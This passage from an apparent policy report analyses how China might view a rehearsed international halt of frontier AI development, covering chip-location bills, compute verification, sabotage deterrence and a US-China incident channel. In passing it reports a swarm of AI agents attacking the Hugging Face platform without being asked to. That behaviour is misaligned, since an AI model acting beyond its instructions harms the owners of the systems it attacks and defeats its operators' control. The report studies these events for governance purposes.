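Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20 that August, and in September told some of the largest to stop buying another Nvidia chip. But in January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner. That would have been a strange decision if officials were certain that Washington could turn Nvidia chips off. They may have thought the risk was real but less harmful than going without the chips. They may also have used the security complaint to help Chinese chipmakers or to gain an advantage in trade talks. China had been trying to replace American chips for years,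 so the dispute at most strengthened an existing policy.

### The American chip-location bills

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop smugglers from taking restricted chips to China. The strictest method under discussion is a "ping". A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

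maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Beijing or Shanghai. A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the method may reveal only a chip's general location, which is an advantage for owners who want to keep the exact location private. The method works only if the key that identifies the chip stays secret.

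A ping doesn't let anyone turn a chip off, and the bill wouldn't necessarily require pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require some way of checking whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. The department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of pings, though Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they expected.

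The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The only evidence for this is Foster's word, since the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. But in December 2025 Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips were in. The Chinese regulator's claim that tracking technology was mature therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2025, though its claim about remote shutdown still lacks similar support.

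Supporters also argue that Beijing has nothing to fear from the bill. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes, from an earlier version, provides only that nobody may read the act as *requiring* a kill switch. Chinese lawyers would surely notice that a later administration could still ask Nvidia for one under that wording.

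Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. A government could refuse to renew the licence, which would have much the same effect as a kill switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also includes licensing among its tools, so people who want a worldwide halt and people who want to contain China could end up asking for the same hardware. A state that already suspected the organisers of a drill would find this overlap hard to ignore.

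By December 2026 Congress was close to acting on chip controls. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Support grew in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal over national security. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

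The sales ban would limit the tracking rule's reach, because if American companies sell fewer chips to China, Washington will have fewer there to track or switch off. A halt drill that relied on controls in American chips would then mostly affect allies and neutral states, while Chinese companies trained models on Huawei chips.

### China's rare-earth controls

China controls a chokepoint of its own because it refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Within about two months, some carmakers had to pause production. Companies also complained that the licence applications asked for sensitive details about their products and customers, so the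 rule let China monitor buyers as well as cut off their supply.

On 9 October China extended the controls to some foreign-made goods that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and said it would review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. But after he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

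The United States also began to look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The chokepoint claim predicts this response, though American officials had worried about rare earths since China restricted them in 2010. By 2025 there was still no alternative supply large enough to prevent the shortage.

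Green and Long's reasoning fits this case well. China could safely reveal its power because the United States had no quick countermeasure, and it won a concession within weeks. If a halt drill included a brief stop to chip exports, China could briefly stop rare-earth exports in reply and call that a drill too. Each government might mean to lift its restriction on time, but neither could be sure that the other would.

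### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has also used export controls against an American company. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Anthropic suspended them entirely to comply. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

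The withdrawal gave outsiders much of the information that a drill would. They learned which department could order a deployment halted, which the executive order on frontier models had not specified, and what kind of law it would use. They also learned that an order can cut off every customer of a hosted model at once, because the company runs the model on computers it controls. An order could not cut off everyone using a model that people had already downloaded.

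The episode did not show that the government could stop training. Withdrawing a finished model cuts off its users, who notice at once and complain. If a company secretly kept a training run going, no users would notice, and inspectors would have to find the run themselves.

Anthropic complied, and a month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the laboratory employees' statement on pacing AI development. That was hardly a protest against government control, though Nolan describes the restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. No Chinese countermeasure has come to light. Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so Beijing lost little. Customers in other countries had more reason for concern, because an American decision in which they had no say had cut off their service. A halt drill that interrupted finished models would have the same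 effect on them.

### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but that inspection also reveals the inspected state's weaknesses to its rival. Sometimes the rival needs more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. Neither government can then accept limits, even though both would prefer them to an arms race.

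Iraq shows why a host might worry. In the 1990s UN inspectors looked for its banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain bombed some of the services' buildings in December 1998.

A made-up example shows how this could block a halt. Suppose a state has ten large AI sites and could hide a forbidden training run at any one of them. Inspectors who visit *x* sites at random have an *x*/10 chance of finding it. If the rival insists on at least a 60% chance, inspectors must visit six sites. If the host thinks opening more than three would expose too much, the two governments cannot agree. But suppose a sealed meter detects training just as well as a visit and reveals only a third as much. The host could then accept meters at up to nine sites, so the governments could agree on any number from six to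 nine.

A short drill makes this conflict worse. Shortening the halt reduces the gain from cheating but not the exposure from inspections. An inspector who learns the layout of a cluster during a two-day exercise still knows it a year later. A government might therefore accept inspectors for a halt that it believed would prevent a catastrophe but refuse them for a rehearsal.

Some people answer that much of this information is already public. Large data centres are hard to hide, and chip makers and sellers keep customer records. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures come from the team behind one proposal for a deal, and nobody has tested them against a government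 trying to hide its chips. Still, they suggest that a drill would reveal little about where most compute is. It could reveal more about what the chips are doing, how well the operators guard them and how quickly they recover from an interruption, because customer records don't cover these things.

It would be better to design inspections that disclose less. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little data, but it couldn't work efficiently with other groups on a large training run.

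For example, if 128 chips together produce a million tokens (pieces of text) a second at four bytes each, they need to send out 4 megabytes a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, means repeatedly exchanging corrections to them. At two bytes each, one full set of corrections comes to 200 gigabytes, which would take about 14 hours to send at that rate. An ordinary training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. Inspectors could therefore enforce the limit without reading any code, although they would need physical access to the site. The limit would have to become stricter over time because developers are finding ways to train with much less communication.

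Scher and Thiergart also discuss secure processors that would sit beside each AI chip and confirm what it was doing without revealing the details. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But they judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, so a drill today would have to use crude methods, which reveal the most detail.

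### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects and that this could keep the peace. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. In their account, no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could covertly interfere with training or, at the extreme, bomb data centres.

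If any state that bids for dominance in AI already risks an attack on its projects, a halt drill would add only a little to that threat. It might even help, because a state that could prove it had stopped would give its rivals less reason to attack. But the threat probably doesn't deter much at present. According to the Carnegie Endowment, America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and they would be unlikely to do so if they expected someone to destroy the clusters. However, the companies may not see themselves as bidding for dominance, and a rival may be waiting for a clearer sign.

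Finding that sign is the difficulty that Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, raises. A state can deter a bid for dominance only if it can recognise one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of making a real bid in a given year, that intelligence would detect it 80% of the time, and that intelligence would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When an alarm came, the chance that the bid was real would be:

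(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14%

Six out of seven alarms would be false, so a state that answered each one with sabotage would usually be attacking a rival that had done nothing unusual. If the two states had practised a halt, it could instead ask the rival to stop the suspicious work for two days and admit inspectors while the governments talked. This would help only if the rival believed that the inspectors weren't choosing targets.

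### Plan A and the computers within reach

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040*, a plan that would make shared vulnerability part of a treaty. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that each side could audit. They would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, and Rodriguez and Cox put its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars.

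The plan assumes that each side might hide the 1.5% of chips that investigators fail to trace. For a country with 10 million chips, that would be 150,000, which is more than a frontier training run takes, according to Barnett. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The plan would put each side's newest computers where the other could destroy them, so that neither government could leave the deal and race ahead with its best hardware. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If China broke the agreement, the United States could destroy the data centres in Canada, and if the United States broke it, China could destroy those in Mongolia.

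This would be safer than MAIM in one respect, because both governments would have agreed to the threat and would know its limits. But Friedman argues that the exposure could tempt either government to attack pre-emptively. That temptation seems weaker than with nuclear missiles, because the attacker's own computers would still be within the other side's reach. A government that feared an attack would have more reason to move its chips home, and its rival might mistake that for the start of a secret project.

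*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, makes two further objections. No instrument can detect when AI becomes too dangerous the way radar detects a missile launch, so the two governments could disagree about whether one of them had broken the deal. Either could also use the threat for unrelated purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying everyone's computers during a trade war. One of the plan's creators replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true, but a leader who signed would be accepting a definite danger from a rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI.

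In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, one participant proposed that instead of holding computers hostage, governments destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a new race would take 10 to 20 years to begin. One of Plan A's creators thought this might be as good as Plan A, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner much more power if nobody else had any. Neither government could rehearse this option, because the factories could not be restored when the exercise ended.

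The critique's most useful point is that Plan A offers almost nothing between an angry phone call and the destruction of both sides' computers. A halt drill could help the two governments develop intermediate responses. In a tabletop exercise, they could start with an ambiguous research result and work out who would examine it, what would pause in the meantime and who could order work to resume. They could practise this long before either had moved any chips to Canada or Mongolia, and without showing each other any data centres.

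## China and proposals for an AI halt in 2026

Plan A depends on Washington and Beijing both wanting a slower race. In 2026 several prominent Americans, most of them at AI companies, proposed slowing or even pausing frontier AI, and Chinese officials and scholars responded. They were responding only to essays and reports, but their responses are the best available guide to how China might interpret a halt drill.

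### American proposals to slow or pause AI

On 4 June Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*. It warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, and wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical analysis from Shanghai, describes the conditions for such a pause: well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

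In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, laboratory employees asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then adopted their language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to.

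In his essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

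In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. He instead proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

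Amodei's rejection of a pause is compatible with Anthropic's position in June, since a company can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause now. Barnett and Scher make the same distinction between an Off Switch (the ability to halt) and a Halt.

President Trump did not want to pause or slow AI development. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, he played down calls for the government to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The American proposals for restraint therefore came from companies and their employees, but only a government could organise an international halt drill.

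### How China responded

The Chinese government responded to the September essay two days later. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper *Global Times* said the essay looked on the surface like a discussion of global AI security, but called it a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

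In his essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger" to the world. His plan called for both China's cooperation and tighter limits on its chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that each country wants to prevent the other from holding a technological chokepoint over it. Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean while Washington restricted its access to compute.

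Relations over AI were already tense that week because the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. CISA would be an obvious agency to organise a halt drill because it ran the American AI tabletop exercises of 2024, but its part in the accusation would make it a poor choice for reassuring China.

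*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to Singapore's Straits Times, argued that nobody should expect China to negotiate after the way Dario Amodei described it in an essay. The letter cited a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. But the study concerned the public, as the writer admits, and the Chinese government agreed to talks on AI less than two weeks after the essay. Hostile language from a company executive may make cooperation harder to defend at home, but it evidently didn't prevent the talks.

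In a June analysis, five researchers at Fudan University's AI governance centre argue that major states treat rapid AI development as a core security interest and won't restrict themselves voluntarily. They say a pause that rests only on agreement among companies therefore "risks becoming a rhetorical tool in state competition". They also suspect Anthropic's motives, because it had filed confidentially to go public three days before its report and released two new models five days after it.

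They also cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed six engineers at the National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other technology firms to put AI on its classified networks. These arrangements give China a concrete reason to worry that military clusters would be exempt. The organisers of a drill could address that worry only by stating whether the drill covered those clusters and letting somebody check.

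The Fudan researchers are less convincing when they argue that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups make a pause unenforceable, because few of these groups have the 10,000 or more chips that frontier training takes. Many of the critics they quote are American, including Trump's adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so distrust of Anthropic's motives is not limited to China. The researchers' university centre also does not speak for the Chinese government.

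The researchers describe Anthropic's report as a call for a pause, but in the sentence they quote, Anthropic asks only for the option to pause. Rivals could easily misread a halt drill in the same way, and might react to an announced test of the organiser's ability to stop as if it had announced an actual stop.

The analysis ends with the US order of 12 June that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied only to non-US nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A Chinese official looking for a precedent would find that the first time Washington forced a halt to a frontier model, its order was aimed at foreigners.

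### What China says it wants

In July 2025 the Chinese government published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Xi Jinping has since called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South and has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI. These plans offer developing countries technology and a role in writing the rules, while the American proposals for a coalition of democracies offer most of them neither.

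China's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, lists AI safety risks alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. In 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". The ministry is responsible for counterintelligence and political security, so it probably counts threats to Communist Party rule as AI risks, as well as loss of control over a model.

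Chinese leaders may therefore see some value in being able to stop AI systems, but they may want that ability only for use at home. Nothing public shows that they have rehearsed stopping frontier training or offered to rehearse this with another country.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US and China agreed to talk about AI. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with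 China* (2026), which included a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

The U.S. and Chinese announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", but researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people. If an American official reported an "SI incident", a Chinese counterpart could not be sure whether the problem was a faulty chatbot or the kind of system the MIRI draft treaty would ban.

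The governments have left more important matters open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models.

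Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency". A channel for reporting incidents avoids most of China's usual objection to transparency, because a government can report that a model has misbehaved without revealing how many chips it owns.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. At best, they make each side less opaque to the other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. If Lonergan is right, the channel shouldn't be expected to slow the race, but it could still carry advance notice of a halt drill.

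### What the November talks produced

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (11 November 2026) reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the November talks as upcoming, so it is unclear whether officials had held a full meeting or only opened the process.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed that AI needs some basic limits and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety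 Coordination* (2026) both contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control.

The next day Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. If it holds, it extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither agreement covers AI training.

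The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), highlights a plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for it. A test of the incident channel, with advance notice, might fit in such a plan, and the CSIS work on Korea suggests that a period of frequent summits is a fairly safe time to try one. But because Trump opposes global rules, American officials would probably have to present the test as crisis management, without suggesting that a halt would follow.

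### Claims of an accident

The channel will be most useful if one government can convince the other that an incident was an accident. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial tabletop exercise on AI concluded that neither side would believe such a claim. Their conclusion makes sense, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident.

Suppose the OpenAI agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face. An American official could have called Beijing and explained, truthfully, that nobody had told the agents to do it. Chinese officials would have wanted to see the agents' instructions and the records of what they did, but might not have waited for an independent investigation before deciding whether to retaliate. METR, an independent evaluator, published its findings on the real attack in late August, more than a month after the break-in.

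A halt drill could give the two governments practice at producing this evidence faster. One side could simulate an incident, preserve the logs and stop the responsible system, and the other could judge whether the evidence supported an accident. The organisers would then reveal whether the scripted incident was an accident or an attack. After several rounds mixing the two, both governments would know how often they had rejected genuine evidence and believed faked evidence.

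Godek and Elmgren, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), propose a standing dialogue where this would fit. Participants would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee separate subgroups of technical, industry and cybersecurity officials, and existing defence channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world.

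Including companies would help, since their engineers hold the logs and would carry out any stop. But a company might fear that a frank report to a foreign government would lead to lawsuits or fines at home, so the two governments would have to decide in advance what a company could share and whether anyone could use it in court.

### Who would gain from a freeze

China's reaction to a drill would also depend on whether it expected to gain or lose from a real halt. Its models are close behind the leading ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, trailed the best closed models on public sale by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

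These figures may understate the American lead because they cover only public models. Anthropic, for example, withheld a model called Mythos Preview from general release in April and shared it with about 40 organisations. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but outsiders know less about them.

The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In May 2026, a month before it asked for an option to pause, Anthropic wrote that democracies held a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

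A ban on new training would preserve the small American lead in models but prevent American companies from using their extra chips to widen it, so China might do fairly well on models under a freeze. But the United States would still have more chips for running existing models, and could put many more AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

Much would depend on how the agreement treated chips. If China could keep building chip factories during a five-year halt, it might resume AI development at far less of a disadvantage. If the halt also covered its factories, or if American export controls stayed in force during the halt, China would remain second for as long as the agreement lasted. This may be why Chinese critics of Amodei focused on containment.

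Some Americans fear that the plan the *Global Times* called containment would instead help China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Both complaints have some basis, since slower American training would let China catch up in models, while tighter chip controls would make that harder. An organiser could therefore expect critics in both countries to call the same drill a concession to the other side.

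### If China helps to design the drill

Chinese officials are most likely to see a rehearsal as a sign of good faith if they help write the script. They would probably insist that both countries stop at the same hours and that nobody practise action against outsiders. They would also know every message in advance, so a realistic order to shut down a cluster would be much less likely to alarm them than a surprise one.

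Two governments that can write a script for a halt drill together may already have overcome much of the distrust the drill was supposed to reduce. They may also agree only on an easy script. Chinese negotiators could exclude visits to data centres and American negotiators could exclude classified networks, leaving only a few telephone calls. Success in such a drill could make both governments overconfident about a real halt.

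In the 1988 nuclear experiment, each side let the other measure a real explosion, which suggests that jointly designed exercises don't have to be so cautious. But those governments had a disputed treaty to settle, and there is no AI treaty yet. Joint designers could at least agree to add one difficult step each year, such as a decision from a senior official in the first exercise and a sealed meter on one cluster in the second.

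Other countries might find a joint US-Chinese rehearsal less comforting, because they would see the two leading AI powers practising a decision that could interrupt everybody's services. The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict and cooperation, argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond a single democratic coalition. It wants a UN process on verification and a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks. The same reasoning applies to an arrangement between only the United States and China.

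### If China only observes

Observers who could choose which meters to read and report to Beijing through their own channel would have better evidence of what the organisers had stopped than a press release provides. This would make the organisers' good faith somewhat easier to believe. They would learn little from a guided visit to one quiet data hall.

However, observers would also see how much power the organisers have. If two foreign chip suppliers held back deliveries without argument, the Chinese observers might return convinced that the current organisers meant no harm. They might still recommend that China rely less on those suppliers, because the next president could use the same procedure differently.

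The organisers could limit this by leaving suppliers out of any exercise that foreign observers attend. They would then have to test the suppliers separately, and a secret test would cause more alarm than an open one if China discovered it. The least bad compromise may be a public tabletop exercise on supply, under a rule that any restriction would apply equally to every member.

### If China declines to join

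American officials should be cautious about treating a Chinese refusal as proof that China intended to race. China stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative but still cooperated on container inspections.

Some invented numbers show how little a refusal might prove. Suppose that the organisers think there is a 50% chance that China would accept a real halt. They estimate that a China willing to halt would refuse this drill 60% of the time, because of secrecy or a dislike of rules it did not write, and that a China determined to race would refuse 90% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that China would accept a real halt becomes:

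(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

The estimate should fall by ten percentage points, which is far from proof of bad intentions. If the organisers had invited China while the script could still be changed and offered to protect its sites, a willing China might refuse only 20% of the time, and a refusal would lower the estimate to about 18%. Organisers who want to learn from China's answer therefore need to send an invitation that a cautious government could accept.

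Politicians might not reason this way. Members of Congress who oppose a halt could present a Chinese refusal as a reason to train faster, and the drill might then speed up the race instead of slowing it. Asking China privately before inviting it publicly would reduce this risk, because China could refuse without publicity.

A drill that China had declined to join would probably not alarm it much if the participants stopped only their own training, since Chinese companies would gain two days. China would be more alarmed if the participants used its refusal as a reason to practise enforcement against it.

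### If the organisers leave China out

A drill without China may be the easiest to arrange. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate among themselves, and Chatham House suggests starting with existing partnerships of Western states. Leaving China out could also spare Washington a domestic argument about letting Chinese officials near its data centres.

If the states that enforce limits on China's chips rehearsed a halt, Beijing would most likely see the drill as containment, particularly if it took place around the time of a new export restriction like the one before the Shenzhen summit. The organisers could say that the two were unrelated, but the same commerce officials might be responsible for both. China has already objected to plans for it to show restraint while its chips are limited, and many Chinese officials would see the drill as a step towards carrying out such a plan.

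Excluding China may alone matter less than this suggests, since China would lose nothing if other countries stopped training for two days. Allies also have good reasons to hold the first drill in private, since a failed shutdown in front of Chinese observers would be embarrassing and might make a real halt less credible. The private drill could be sensible preparation for a later one that includes China.

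The organisers could test their own motives by asking whether they would send Beijing the script. If it covers only their own companies, they would lose little by sending most of it. If they would withhold it because it includes blocking chips or disabling clusters, China's suspicion would be largely correct.

### If China leads and the United States stays away

China could also organise a halt drill with partners in the Global South, without the United States. Beijing has more control over its large technology companies than Washington has over American ones, so it might be able to stop their AI training quickly. It could present the drill as proof that China is a responsible power that keeps AI under human control.

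Many Americans would doubt that the stop was real. They would ask about military clusters and hidden training runs, as the Fudan researchers asked about American classified networks. They might also suspect that China was practising state control over foreign users or preparing to combine an AI halt with limits on rare earths. Inviting inspectors to Chinese sites would answer some of these doubts, but the inspectors would still not know what lay outside the declared sites.

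A stop confined to Chinese companies would threaten the United States less than an American-led enforcement drill would threaten China. Chinese developers are behind, and people who have already downloaded their models could keep using them. Washington might welcome the extra time. Trump's view that whoever wins in AI wins overall would give American companies a reason to keep working while Chinese companies stopped.

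Organisers can check a drill's script for bias by imagining that China was running it. If American officials would not trust a Chinese drill that exempted military sites and gave observers one guided tour, they have no good reason to expect China to trust an American drill with the same rules.

### Would an American pause signal seriousness?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks the United States should go much further than a drill. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and "signal seriousness to China". The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

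A long pause would certainly be a costly signal. If Raschka's estimate of a three-month American lead in public models is about right, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, a three-month pause would erase that lead. A government seeking dominance would be very unlikely to accept that. A two-day drill would use up about 2% of the lead, so it would be much weaker evidence that a government isn't seeking dominance.

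A stop limited to training might delay AI progress by less time than the stop itself lasts. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in place while AI took over more of the research. Lifland also values the waiting period as practice. These figures come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but Chinese analysts could make similar calculations. They might dismiss a live drill that stopped pretraining but left thousands of AI agents working on the next model.

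Whether a longer pause would persuade China depends on who ordered it. A company could not commit a president who had rejected global rules, and a president could reverse his own pause as quickly as he had ordered it. If export controls stayed in force, Beijing could argue that the United States was pausing while keeping China short of chips. Lifland's published fallback plan, for Washington to try to slow China down if the talks fail, would add to the suspicion.

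Nuclear history gives the idea limited support. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 helped push Eisenhower to offer a moratorium, but when the Soviet Union stopped again in 1985, the United States kept testing. A one-sided halt can pressure a rival without earning its trust, and Chinese leaders face less public pressure than Eisenhower did.

Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is a strong argument against an open-ended American pause that China does not join, but a weak one against a two-day drill or a halt that both countries can verify. His other reasons are that he believes companies can build AI safely and worries about losing its benefits. On these points, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower work, far longer than the American lead. Amodei thinks that the right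 choices can make the risk very small.

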